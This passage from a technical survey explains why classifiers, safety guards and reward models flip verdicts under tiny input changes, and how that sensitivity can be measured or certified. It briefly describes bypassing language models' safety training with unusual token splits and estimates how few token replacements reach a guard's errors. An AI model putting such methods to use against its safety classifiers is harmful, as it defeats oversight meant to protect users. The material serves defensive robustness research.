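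Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and all its errors form a cap around the north pole. In this many dimensions, a single coordinate follows a normal distribution almost exactly, so a cap with 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of $2.33 \times 0.045 \approx 0.10$. The average point is near the equator, so it is only about 0.10 away from an error. A classical theorem says that a cap is the shape that keeps errors farthest from the average point. Any other arrangement of the same number of errors would put them even closer. If $\mu$ is the error rate and $n$ the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

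$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$. (The proof sketch in the paper has an extra factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which the geometry doesn't require and which the paper's own plotted curve omits.)

With an error rate of one in a million, the number of standard deviations is 4.75 and the distance is 0.21. Errors are 10,000 times rarer than at a 1% error rate, but the average point is only about twice as far from an error.

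This limit applies to every classifier, however it was trained. Gilmer and colleagues tested 60 networks of three designs, trained on anything from 1,000 examples to an unlimited supply. Wherever they could estimate the error rate, the measured distance to errors was close to the largest value the theorem allows. So on this task, moving errors farther away requires a lower error rate.

The squaring network also shows how a model can be nearly perfect without having learned the task. It assigns a point to the outer sphere if

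$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 > 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the $\alpha_i$ are learned. The network is right everywhere only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. For a random point on the inner sphere, though, each $z_i^2$ is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of all the $\alpha_i$, and values that are too high cancel out values that are too low. After training on a million examples, 325 of the 500 values were outside the correct range, or 394 according to a chart in the same paper. The estimated error rate was still no more than one in a hundred billion.

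Training can even create such errors. When the same network started from a perfect solution, errors appeared within 1,000 training steps, because training lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

The result doesn't carry over directly to real images, as Gilmer and colleagues showed for MNIST. They constructed a set that contains about 1% of the digits and is on average 6.59 away from the rest in $L_2$ norm, so a classifier that was wrong only on this set would be very robust. The network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. Those errors could have been about five times as far away, so something other than geometry must have brought them so close.

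### The same calculation for text

A similar limit holds for text under a strong assumption. Suppose a text consists of $n$ tokens drawn independently of each other, and a guard is wrong on a share $p$ of all such texts. Let $f$ be the number of tokens one has to replace in a text to reach the nearest error. Replacing one token changes $f$ by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality, published in 1989, says that such a quantity rarely falls far below its mean $m$:

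$$P(f \le m - t) \le e^{-2t^2/n}$$

If $t$ is set to $m$, the left side becomes the probability that $f$ is 0, which is the probability $p$ that the text is already an error. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m \le \sqrt{\frac{n \ln(1/p)}{2}}$$

For a text of 1,000 tokens, the average number of replacements is at most 48, or about 5% of the text, at an error rate of 1%, and at most 83 at an error rate of one in a million. At an error rate of 1%, the limit for a document of 100,000 tokens is 480, or about 0.5%. For a prompt of 20 tokens it is about 7, a third of the prompt, so the limit is not very informative for short inputs.

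A real set of errors could come close to these limits. Suppose each token has a 50% chance of being a formal word, and the guard is wrong on the 1% of texts with the most formal words. An average text of 1,000 tokens has 500 formal words, and the errors start at about 537, so replacing about 37 informal tokens with formal words is enough to turn an average text into one the guard gets wrong.

Words in real text depend on the words around them and on the topic, so the assumption of independence fails. If a guard is wrong about every text on one rare topic and right about everything else, a text about gardening may be hundreds of replacements away from the nearest error. The texts that the calculation reaches may also be meaningless, because the replacement tokens don't have to form sentences. Replacing 48 tokens is also enough to turn a harmless request into a harmful one, in which case the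 guard should change its verdict.

### When are nearby errors unavoidable?

The sphere theorem ties nearby errors to the error rate, so a perfect classifier escapes it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, looked for conditions under which no classifier escapes. They treated an image as a point in a cube, with one dimension per pixel and values from 0 to 1, and made three assumptions:

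- The classifier gives a label to every point in the cube.
- The class in question gets no more than half of the cube's volume.
- The images of that class are spread out, so the density of the class has a finite maximum $U$, where $U = 1$ means that the images fill the cube evenly.

Under these conditions, the classifier either gets a random image of the class wrong, or gives a different label to some point within an $L_2$ distance of $\epsilon$, with probability at least

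$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-\pi \epsilon^2}}{2 \pi \epsilon}$$

This exponent comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a typo in the original theorem.

If the class fills the cube evenly, a distance of 1 is enough for a probability of 99.3%. In an image with 10,000 pixels, a change of that length can alter each pixel by just 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice.

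The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on $U$, however. If the pixels of a class only take values in the lower half of their range, the class occupies a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the cube. $U$ is then at least $2^n$, and the theorem guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about $0.47\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 pixels that is 47, which is more than the typical distance of 41 between two random points in the cube.

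A classifier can also avoid the theorem's result by declining to label some inputs. The Bangla guard does something similar when it sends doubtful prompts to review, although an attacker could still push harmless prompts into the review queue. The theorem also assumes that a small change never alters the true label, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that it can.

Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the limit for the best possible classifier grows in proportion to the $L_2$ norm of the image. An image twice as wide has twice the norm and allows twice the perturbation, so the extra dimensions make no difference. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072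 numbers each. The photograph classifiers were much easier to fool, even after adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed examples. The team suggested that photographs vary more than digits, so their classes are more spread out and $U$ is smaller.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked in June 2026 whether classes of real images are spread out enough for these theorems to apply. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and computer-generated images that a classifier had to match to the program that made them. For each class, they measured the volume of a box containing all its images and wrote it as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For the seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the share of the cube that the classes occupy shrinks extremely fast as resolution grows.

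With $\lambda = 2.91$, the theorem guarantees a nearby error only if the mean squared change per pixel exceeds $2.91/\pi \approx 0.93$, which is almost as large as changing every pixel from black to white. Actual attacks need a mean squared change of about 0.0001 or less. The boxes are probably too small, because the team had only 300 original images per class of seeds and made 100 altered copies of each. But $\lambda$ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to cover attacks of this size.

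Even so, smaller changes were enough to cause errors as resolution increased. The team trained 192 networks of four designs, with and without defences, on versions of the same pictures from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They measured the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between the lowest and highest resolutions, this change shrank by a factor of about 6 for the food pictures and more than 20 for the computer-generated ones.

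These factors lie between two simple predictions. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest. If the cube theorem applied with a constant $U$, the total length of the change would stay the same and its mean square would fall by a factor of 39. If the larger images were enlarged copies, as with the MNIST digits, the mean square would stay the same. In the experiment, the total length grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.6. At higher resolution, a smaller change per pixel was therefore enough to fool the networks, although the total change was larger.

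The experiment can't show what causes the trend. An attack may not find the smallest perturbation that works, and larger images contain fine detail that smaller ones lack, which gives a network more to rely on. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is the networks' design or the combination of geometry and data.

In the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) calls the sphere result a warning about geometry and says it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Zhao adds that for some learning problems, enough data would identify a robust classifier in principle, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from averages over the data can find it.

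### Directions that no training example covers

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that errors lie close to the data because training doesn't constrain the network in most of the surrounding space. Handwritten versions of a digit differ mainly in a few ways, such as slant and thickness, so they form a thin surface in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A network can classify every point on this surface correctly and still be wrong just off it. The more directions lead off the surface, the more room there is for such errors.

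Suppose a linear classifier receives 10,000 coordinates, and 9,900 of them are zero in every training example. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the coordinate it multiplies, so the 9,900 unused weights keep their random starting values, say +0.1 or −0.1, unless the developer also penalizes large weights. These weights don't affect scores on ordinary test data, because their coordinates are zero there too. But shifting each of those coordinates by 0.01, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by 9.9.

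The obvious remedy is to train on perturbed copies within a distance $\epsilon$ of each training example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that in high dimensions these copies cover only a tiny share of the region that needs protection, which is everything within $\epsilon$ of the surface. For 1,000 training examples on a flat square of area 1 and a distance of 0.1, their formula puts the share at no more than

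$$\frac{2\pi \epsilon^2 \times 1{,}000}{d} \approx \frac{63}{d}$$

in $d$ dimensions. Discs of radius 0.1 around 1,000 points are easily enough to cover the square itself, since their total area is 31 times as large. But balls of the same radius fill at most 6.3% of the surrounding region in 1,000 dimensions and 0.6% in 10,000. In so many dimensions, nearly every point of the region is almost 0.1 away from the square, so a ball reaches it only if a training example lies almost directly beneath it.

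The theorem describes a learner whose answers are guaranteed only inside the balls, so a real network may still be correct in the uncovered part. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a classifier copying the label of the nearest training example can need far fewer examples for the same protection, so the problem depends on the learning method as well as the data.

Protecting a model against one kind of small change can leave it exposed to another. When two classes of data lie on concentric spheres, the boundary that best resists $L_\infty$ changes comes closer to the data in $L_2$ distance than the best $L_2$ boundary does, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

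Results on enlarged MNIST digits support the idea that uncovered directions matter. Enlarging a digit adds directions off the surface but no new variation. This doesn't make the best possible classifier more vulnerable, but the classifiers that Shafahi and colleagues trained in the ordinary way were much easier to fool on enlarged digits than on the originals. The number of uncovered directions can't be the only factor, though. Digits vary less than photographs, so at about the same number of pixels they should leave more directions uncovered, yet the digit classifiers were harder to fool. The distance between the classes presumably matters as well.

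Some errors also lie on the surface. The sphere experiment had only one direction off the surface, and the errors Gilmer and colleagues found were on the sphere itself.

### Features that predict well but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. They altered images slightly so that a network misclassified them, labelled each image with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the training images looked mislabelled. The new network still classified ordinary images much better than chance, so the alterations must have contained information that is useful on unaltered images.

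A calculation shows why ordinary training would favour such patterns. Suppose a classifier can use one obvious feature that gives the right answer for 95% of inputs. It can also use 10,000 weak features, each of which averages +0.03 for harmful inputs and −0.03 for harmless ones and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is right only 51% of the time. But the sum of the weak features averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so it has the wrong sign for only 0.13% of inputs. Training for accuracy will therefore make the classifier rely on the weak features. Shifting each one by 0.06 in the wrong direction, a small fraction of its standard deviation, then makes the classifier wrong on 99.87% of inputs.

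In this example the classifier hasn't learned anything false, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't change what it relies on. Making it ignore the weak features would lower its accuracy by almost five percentage points. If uncovered directions were the only problem, a model could be more robust without being less accurate on ordinary inputs.

A model can also be highly accurate without using all the information that determines the label. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that a simplified version of their squaring network could ignore 62% of its 2,000 input dimensions and still have an error rate of about one in a hundred trillion. The true class depends on every coordinate, so someone could cause an invariance failure by changing only the ignored coordinates, moving a point to the other sphere without changing the model's output.

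### One character, several tokens

Language models have another cause, tokenisation, that image classifiers don't have. A tokeniser splits text into tokens by matching strings of characters against a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a separate list of numbers for each token. Suppose the vocabulary contains all single letters and the strings "re", "ution" and "revolution". Then "revolution" is one token, but the misspelling "revalution" becomes five: "re", "v", "a", "l" and "ution". After this one-letter change, the model receives none of the numbers it previously received for the word.

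In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the text the same and changed only how they divided it into tokens. For example, they gave a model "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" instead of "revolution". With random splits, the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model fell by 29.8%. Much of the testing used puzzles about the letters inside words, which should be especially sensitive to how the words are split.

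The effect was smaller on more ordinary questions. The team gave a Llama model with eight billion parameters ten solved examples and then a question, which they split at random into about four times as many tokens. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 72.3% on the letter puzzles. On six general multiple-choice tests it fell by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, a modest drop for that much splitting.

Most language models are trained only on the standard split of each word, so a different split produces inputs that training didn't cover, much as a small step off the surface does for images. Results from Steger and colleagues fit this explanation. When they fine-tuned the smaller model on randomly split text, its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions, and it did no worse on the standard split.

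These experiments don't measure the effect of typing errors, because the characters never changed. Ordinary users can't choose how text is split into tokens, because the developer's tokeniser does that. Steger and colleagues cite an attack by Geh and colleagues (2025), who bypassed the safety training of language models by searching for unusual splits of a request without changing its content. Such an attack needs access to the tokens.

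### Which explanations hold for text models?

Of these causes, the experiments above tested only tokenisation directly on language models, and those models answered questions rather than judging safety or quality. Wu and colleagues found that reward models lost accuracy when text contained typing errors or look-alike letters. Tokenisation could explain this, since both changes make the tokeniser use different tokens. But it can't explain why a fluent paraphrase can reverse a model's judgement, since the paraphrase consists of ordinary words that are split into tokens in the standard way.

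Fragile features are the best-supported explanation for reward models' failures on nearly identical inputs. In *reWordBench*, boxed results and "good" and "bad" comments misled some models. These cues are fragile because they are easy to change without changing the substance of an answer. The trade-off between robustness and accuracy also appears in the regularised reward model, which became more robust but less accurate on the original texts.

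The evidence is weaker for paraphrases, because suppressing the features that *Preference Instability in Reward Models* identifies as the cause of the reversals worked barely better than suppressing random ones.

The last step of many reward models computes a linear score from the hidden state, so the argument about adding up tiny changes applies exactly to that step. Liu and colleagues improved rankings considerably by removing a few directions from that step's weights. However, users can't set the hidden state directly, so only shifts that some actual wording produces can cause a flip. There is no comparable evidence that adding up is the main cause of flips in the rest of the network or in guards.

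Experiments on enlarged digits support the theorem about uncovered directions, and unfamiliar splits and look-alike letters are plausible examples of the same problem in text. But sentences are separate points rather than a continuous surface, so it is harder to say what the thin surface would be for text, and the theorem's numbers don't transfer to guards or reward models.

Concentration of measure has the weakest support as an explanation for text. Its predictions closely match measurements on artificial spheres, but MNIST errors are much closer to ordinary inputs than geometry requires, and the classes of real photographs violate the assumptions of the theorem about unavoidable errors. For text there is only a calculation that assumes independent tokens. It predicts that the share of tokens someone has to replace to reach an error shrinks as inputs get longer, and researchers could test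 this on guards.

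## How can sensitivity around a single input be measured or bounded?

The geometric theorems describe the average distance between an input and the nearest error, but a developer often needs to know whether a particular prompt or pair of answers lies next to a failure region. The measures of this local sensitivity that use the least compute need a single run of the model and give an estimate. The strongest measures give a certificate, but they need thousands of runs per input and cover only types of change chosen in advance.

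### The margin

The margin costs almost nothing, because the model computes its score anyway. For a model that answers yes or no, researchers often measure it in log-odds:

$$m = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A margin of 0 means both answers are equally likely, and a margin of 2 means "yes" has a probability of about 88%.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, tested how well this margin predicts flips. They asked four models that process both images and text yes-or-no questions about pictures, then added a random Wikipedia passage unrelated to the picture. Depending on the model and the test, 2.3–20.5% of the answers changed. Adding a line before the passage to say that the passage was possibly related to the picture raised the highest rate to 42.0%. Across models and tests, the flip rate was highest for the answers with the smallest margins and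 fell as the margin grew.

The team also found a simple rule that links the margins before and after the passage:

$$m_{\text{after}} \approx a \, m_{\text{before}} + b$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on a test about which objects a picture contains, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05, and the rule explained 90% of the variation. The new margin is zero where the old one was $1.05/0.55 \approx 1.91$, so the rule predicts that every "yes" with a probability below about 87% becomes a "no" and every "no" stays the same. The share of "yes" answers fell in most of the experiments. A similar shift in guards would explain why about 70% of the flips that She and colleagues caused by adding documents went from "unsafe" to "safe", but none of the four models was a safety classifier.

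The proposed explanation is that a language model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the text it receives. If the passage takes 45% of the attention, 55% of the original margin remains, and the passage adds 45% of its own leaning towards "yes" or "no". This explains the form of the rule but fits one finding less well. Claiming that the passage was related to the image lowered $a$ considerably and left $b$ roughly the same. If the passage had simply received more attention, $b$ should have grown too, unless the passage's own leaning weakened at the same time.

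A large margin does not guarantee stability either. Huang and Zhang found flips even on items where the model was certain. The distance to the boundary depends on the margin and on how steeply the score falls.

### The gradient, and where it misleads

The gradient $\nabla s(x)$ of a score $s$ lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of the input. For text, these are the coordinates of the token embeddings. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by about $\nabla s(x) \cdot \delta$. Among all perturbations of length $\epsilon$, the one along the gradient changes the score most, by about $\epsilon \|\nabla s(x)\|_2$. Dividing the margin by the gradient norm therefore gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary:

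$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{\text{margin}}{\|\nabla s(x)\|_2}$$

The estimate takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. It can be badly wrong where the output has saturated, meaning the output is so close to its maximum or minimum that it hardly changes.

Suppose a guard receives a single number $x$, computes the log-odds $z = 20(x - 0.5)$ and converts them into a probability $p$. At $x = 1$ the log-odds are 10 and $p$ is 0.99995. The slope of the probability is $20\,p(1-p)$, or about 0.0009, and the margin to a threshold of 0.5 is almost 0.5. Dividing the margin by the slope gives an estimated distance of about 550, but the true distance is 0.5, because $p$ reaches the threshold at $x = 0.5$. For the log-odds, the margin is 10 and the slope is 20, so the same calculation gives the correct distance.

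Switching to log-odds doesn't help if the gradient vanishes in an earlier layer. The gradient of a ReLU unit is zero for every negative input. Suppose the score is $1 - \text{ReLU}(100(x - 0.1))$ and the threshold is 0.5. At $x = 0$ the gradient is zero and the estimated distance to the threshold is infinite, but the verdict changes at $x = 0.105$. A small gradient is therefore weak evidence that nearby inputs get the same verdict.

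### The local Lipschitz constant

A guarantee has to take into account every point in a neighbourhood, not only the input itself. The local Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change within a distance $R$ of the input:

$$L = \max_{y \neq z} \frac{|s(y) - s(z)|}{\|y - z\|}$$

A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can't change the score by more than $L\epsilon$, so the verdict is safe against every perturbation shorter than

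$$\text{safe radius} = \frac{\text{margin}}{L}$$

as long as this radius is no larger than $R$. With a margin of 0.4 and $L = 2$, the safe radius is 0.2.

In the flat ReLU example, a neighbourhood of radius 0.2 includes the steep part, so $L$ is 100 and the safe radius is $0.5/100 = 0.005$. This radius is correct but far too cautious, because in a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 the score is constant, $L$ is 0 and the whole neighbourhood is safe. A developer may therefore have to try several neighbourhood sizes.

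When a reward model ranks two answers, both can change at once. Suppose $L$ is 2 for each answer in the pair from the first section, with rewards of 2.0 and 1.6. If only one answer changes, the order is guaranteed to hold for any change smaller than 0.2. If both change, the higher reward can fall while the lower one rises, so the order is guaranteed only if each change is smaller than 0.1.

$L$ is hard to find for a real network. Sampling pairs of nearby points gives only a lower limit on $L$, so a safe radius computed from it is too large. Multiplying together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a distance gives a valid upper limit, but often one too large to be useful. If each of ten layers stretches distances by at most a factor of 2, the limit is 1,024, and a margin of 0.4 yields a safe radius of about 0.0004. The true $L$ may be far smaller, since the directions one layer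 stretches most need not be the ones the next layer stretches most.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, uses the same multiplication for systems that pass the output of one step to another. If step $j$ magnifies a change by at most $g_j$ and step $i$ has the margin $m_i$, the whole system tolerates an input change of up to

$$\min_i \frac{m_i}{\prod_{j<i} g_j}$$

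Suppose the first step of a system has a margin of 0.3 and magnifies changes by a factor of up to 4, and the second step has a margin of 0.4. The first step tolerates a change of 0.3 to the input, but the second tolerates a change of only $0.4/4 = 0.1$ to the input, so the system's limit is 0.1.

### Why exact checking is hard

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a program could in principle check every linear piece near an input and determine exactly whether the verdict changes anywhere. But the number of pieces can be enormous, and no known method is fast in the worst case. The difficulty remains even with few inputs, as the following construction shows by encoding a hard problem in a network with a single input and six units per layer.

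The puzzle is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. For the list 3, 5, 8 and the target 11 the answer is yes, because 3 + 8 = 11. The network's input is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and each layer uses it to decide whether to include one number from the list. The decision $b$ is 0 if $x \le 1/3$ and 1 if $x \ge 2/3$, and it rises in a straight line in between. The layer adds $b$ times its number to a running total $S$, adds the smaller of $b$ and $1 - b$ to a penalty $P$, and passes on $3x - 2b$ as the next $x$. After the last layer, the score is

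$$|S - T| + M P$$

where $T$ is the target and $M$ is the largest number in the list. ReLU units can compute all of these steps. Each possible selection corresponds to some value of $x$. For $x = 20/27$ the three decisions are 1, 0 and 1, so $S$ is 11 and the score is 0. If no selection adds up to the target, the score is at least 1 for every $x$, because the penalty for a half-made decision is always at least as large as what it gains.

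With a threshold of 0.5, checking whether the verdict changes anywhere within 0.5 of $x = 0.5$ is therefore the same as solving the puzzle. For a list of 100 numbers, the network has about 100 layers and there are about $10^{30}$ possible selections. The puzzle is NP-complete, so a method that checked every such network quickly would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The construction depends on depth, because a network with one input and one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 pieces, which a program can check quickly.

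This is a worst case, and trained networks presumably don't contain such puzzles. Exact checkers work on small networks, but for guard models with billions of parameters, developers have to settle for estimates or bounds that are easier to compute.

### Two models that disagree about a small change

None of these distances works well for paraphrases, because two sentences with the same meaning can have very different token embeddings. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, therefore use a proxy model to measure changes in meaning, alongside the target classifier being tested. They calculate how far a rewording can move the target's embedding while moving the proxy's embedding by at most $\eta$.

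A list of numbers $u$ describes small rewordings of one text, with one number per direction of change. The Jacobian of a model is a table of how fast each coordinate of its embedding changes with each entry of $u$. If $J_M$ is the Jacobian of the target and $J_P$ that of the proxy, the squared shifts of the two embeddings are approximately

$$\|J_M u\|^2 = u^\top A u, \qquad \|J_P u\|^2 = u^\top B u$$

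with $A = J_M^\top J_M$ and $B = J_P^\top J_P$. The task is to make the left expression as large as possible while keeping the right one at or below $\eta^2$. The solution uses the largest number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero $u$ satisfies $Au = \lambda Bu$. Mathematicians call it the largest generalised eigenvalue, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call it the attackability index, $\lambda^*$. The worst shift of the target is $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$.

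Suppose there are only two directions of change, and each moves a different coordinate. One unit of the first moves both the proxy's embedding and the target's by 1. One unit of the second moves the proxy's by 0.1 and the target's by 2. The squared ratios of target movement to proxy movement are 1 and 400, so the index is 400. A rewording along the second direction that moves the proxy's embedding by 0.05 moves the target's by $0.05 \times 20 = 1$.

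A large shift only matters if it points towards the decision boundary. The classifier's last step is linear, with a list of weights $w$ that has length 1. The squared sensitivity in this direction is $\Sigma_w = w^\top J_M B^{-1} J_M^\top w$, which is never larger than $\lambda^*$. If $\gamma$ is the margin, a flip is possible in this approximation when $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w} > \gamma$, so the smallest budget that allows a flip is

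$$Z = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\Sigma_w}}$$

This is again a margin divided by a sensitivity. If the margin in the example is 0.4, $Z$ is 0.4 when the last step uses only the first direction and 0.02 when it uses only the second.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a classifier that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, with Sentence-BERT as the proxy. They used 190 sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly. They took the directions of change from either mathematically blended tokens or real paraphrases (typically about 35 per sentence). The index $\lambda^*$ was typically about 110 times as large as $\Sigma_w$ with blended tokens and 30 times with paraphrases. These are squared quantities, so the worst shift in any direction was about 11 and 5 times as large, respectively, as the worst shift towards the boundary. This made a guarantee based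 on the index alone too cautious to be of much use.

$Z$ was more useful for ranking inputs than for estimating the distance to a label flip. It separated sentences that at least one paraphrase flipped within the median budget from the rest with an AUC of 0.91. As a distance estimate, it was much too pessimistic. The formula implied that up to 97% of sentences could be flipped within the budgets tested, but real paraphrases flipped at most 39%. Every paraphrase that flipped a label was farther from the original than $Z$ predicted. The theory assumes tiny changes, and the predicted shift matched the actual one only up to an $\eta$ of about 0.03, while the closest real paraphrases were about 0.25 away.

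The result also depends on how well the proxy measures differences in meaning. As with the two sentences about tablets, adding "not" may barely change a sentence's embedding. A classifier that correctly changes its output would then have a high index, which would look like a weakness.

### What a failed search proves

In practice, testers generate and check a limited number of paraphrases. If one keeps the meaning but changes the verdict, the input is vulnerable. If none does, the result covers only the paraphrases tested. In the FinBERT experiment, the share of flipped sentences rose from 11% with four paraphrases per sentence to 31% with 25 and 39% with all of them.

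Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a condition under which a failed search does prove something. Suppose that every possible rewording within $\eta - \delta$ of the original has a tested one within $\delta$ of it, as measured by the proxy. In their approximation, the search then finds a shift towards the boundary of at least

$$(\eta - 2\delta)\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$$

A failed search therefore rules out flips up to a budget of $\eta - 2\delta$, which is 0.24 when $\eta = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.03$.

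The condition is almost impossible to meet when there are many directions of change. Covering a ball takes at least as many candidates as the ratio of the volumes. With 32 directions, which is one of the settings in the paper, this is

$$\left(\frac{0.27}{0.03}\right)^{32} = 9^{32} \approx 3 \times 10^{30}$$

A search along the single direction that changes the score fastest would need only about ten evenly spaced candidates, but real sentences rarely lie along such a direction. In the experiment, the paraphrases typically left a gap covering at least 83% of that direction.

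### Low sensitivity to the right changes only

A low sensitivity is only desirable for changes that should not matter. Koomullil's certificates for embeddings therefore compare two kinds of edit. $R_{\text{inv}}$ measures how far the embedding moves under a list of edits that keep the meaning, and $R_{\text{sig}}$ how far it moves under edits that change the meaning. The selective gap is

$$\Delta^2 = R_{\text{sig}}^2 - R_{\text{inv}}^2$$

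and should be positive. If a paraphrase moves an embedding by 0.5 and adding "not" moves it by 0.2, the gap is $0.04 - 0.25 = -0.21$. No cut-off on embedding distance can then accept the paraphrase and reject the negation. A classifier may still tell them apart if the two edits move the embedding in different directions, so a negative gap is a warning and not proof of failure.

On texts from HotpotQA, a public collection of questions and Wikipedia paragraphs, the gap was positive for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries chosen to be difficult. An embedding that works well on documents can therefore be unreliable for short prompts. These figures come from Koomullil's own pilot studies and cover only the listed edits, so they don't bound the effect of other rewordings. He measured embeddings for document search, and a guard's score could behave differently.

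The same comparison would be useful for guards and reward models because it catches both errors that Tramèr and colleagues described. A guard that ignores every edit has zero sensitivity to harmless changes, but its gap is also zero.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without knowledge of the network's inner workings. Its standard form comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). The method makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate, runs a classifier $f$ on each noisy copy and returns the most common verdict. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning verdict.

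If someone shifts the input by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the two clouds overlap and $f$ gives the same verdict wherever they do. The winning share $p$ can therefore only fall gradually. Among all classifiers with the same $p$, it falls fastest for one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If this boundary is at a distance $d$, a copy crosses it only when the noise in that one direction exceeds $d$, so

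$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{and therefore} \quad d = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below $t$. The vote switches only when the input itself reaches the boundary. Even for the worst possible classifier, then, no shift shorter than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

changes the verdict of the vote. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. This is also a case of margin divided by $L$. The quantity $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, so it acts as a margin of 2.33 with $L = 2$.

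Measuring $p$ exactly would take infinitely many copies, so a tester uses $n$ copies to find a value that $p$ exceeds with high confidence. Even if all $n$ copies get the same verdict, this value is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error. The number of copies therefore limits the radius, however stable the classifier is. The table shows the largest possible radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1\%$.

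| Noisy copies | Guaranteed $p$ if all agree | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many copies makes the radius only about two and a half times as large. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the guaranteed $p$ is about 0.976, which gives a radius of about 1.0. Using the observed 0.99 as $p$ would give 1.16.

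More noise also increases the radius for a given $p$, but it makes the copies harder to classify. On an MNIST image with 784 pixels, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has an $L_2$ norm of about $0.5 \times \sqrt{784} = 14$, so the classifier has to recognise digits under noise twelve times as large as the changes the certificate covers. Moving a thin handwritten 1 by one column changes the image by an $L_2$ norm of about 6.3, which is far outside the radius. Developers can also average rewards over noisy copies during training, to keep a policy from exploiting narrow peaks in the reward.

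### Deleting or replacing words

Random numbers can't be added to words, so randomized smoothing for text uses random edits instead. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes each word with a certain probability, classifies the remaining text, and takes a vote over many such copies.

The guarantee follows from what the copies have in common. Suppose the deletion rate is 90% and someone replaces $r$ words. With a probability of $0.9^r$, a copy has lost all the replaced words, and the rest is then the same as for the original text. The winning share can therefore fall by at most $1 - 0.9^r$. If it was 0.99, the verdict stays the same as long as

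$$0.99 - (1 - 0.9^r) > 0.5$$

This holds for up to six replaced words. Deletion alone also protects against up to six inserted words, because a copy that has lost all of them matches a copy of the original. If someone only removes words, Huang and colleagues' formula for a fixed deletion rate covers up to 37 removals, since no new words can influence the verdict.

These guarantees require the classifier to work with a tenth of the text, which is two words on average for a 20-word prompt. With a deletion rate of 50%, the inequality fails even for a single replaced word. Longer texts tolerate more deletion, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with the length of the text. Keeping 20 words on average means deleting 80% of a 100-word text and 98% of a 1,000-word text. At a winning share of 0.99, the guarantee covers 3 replaced words in the shorter text and 33 in the longer one.

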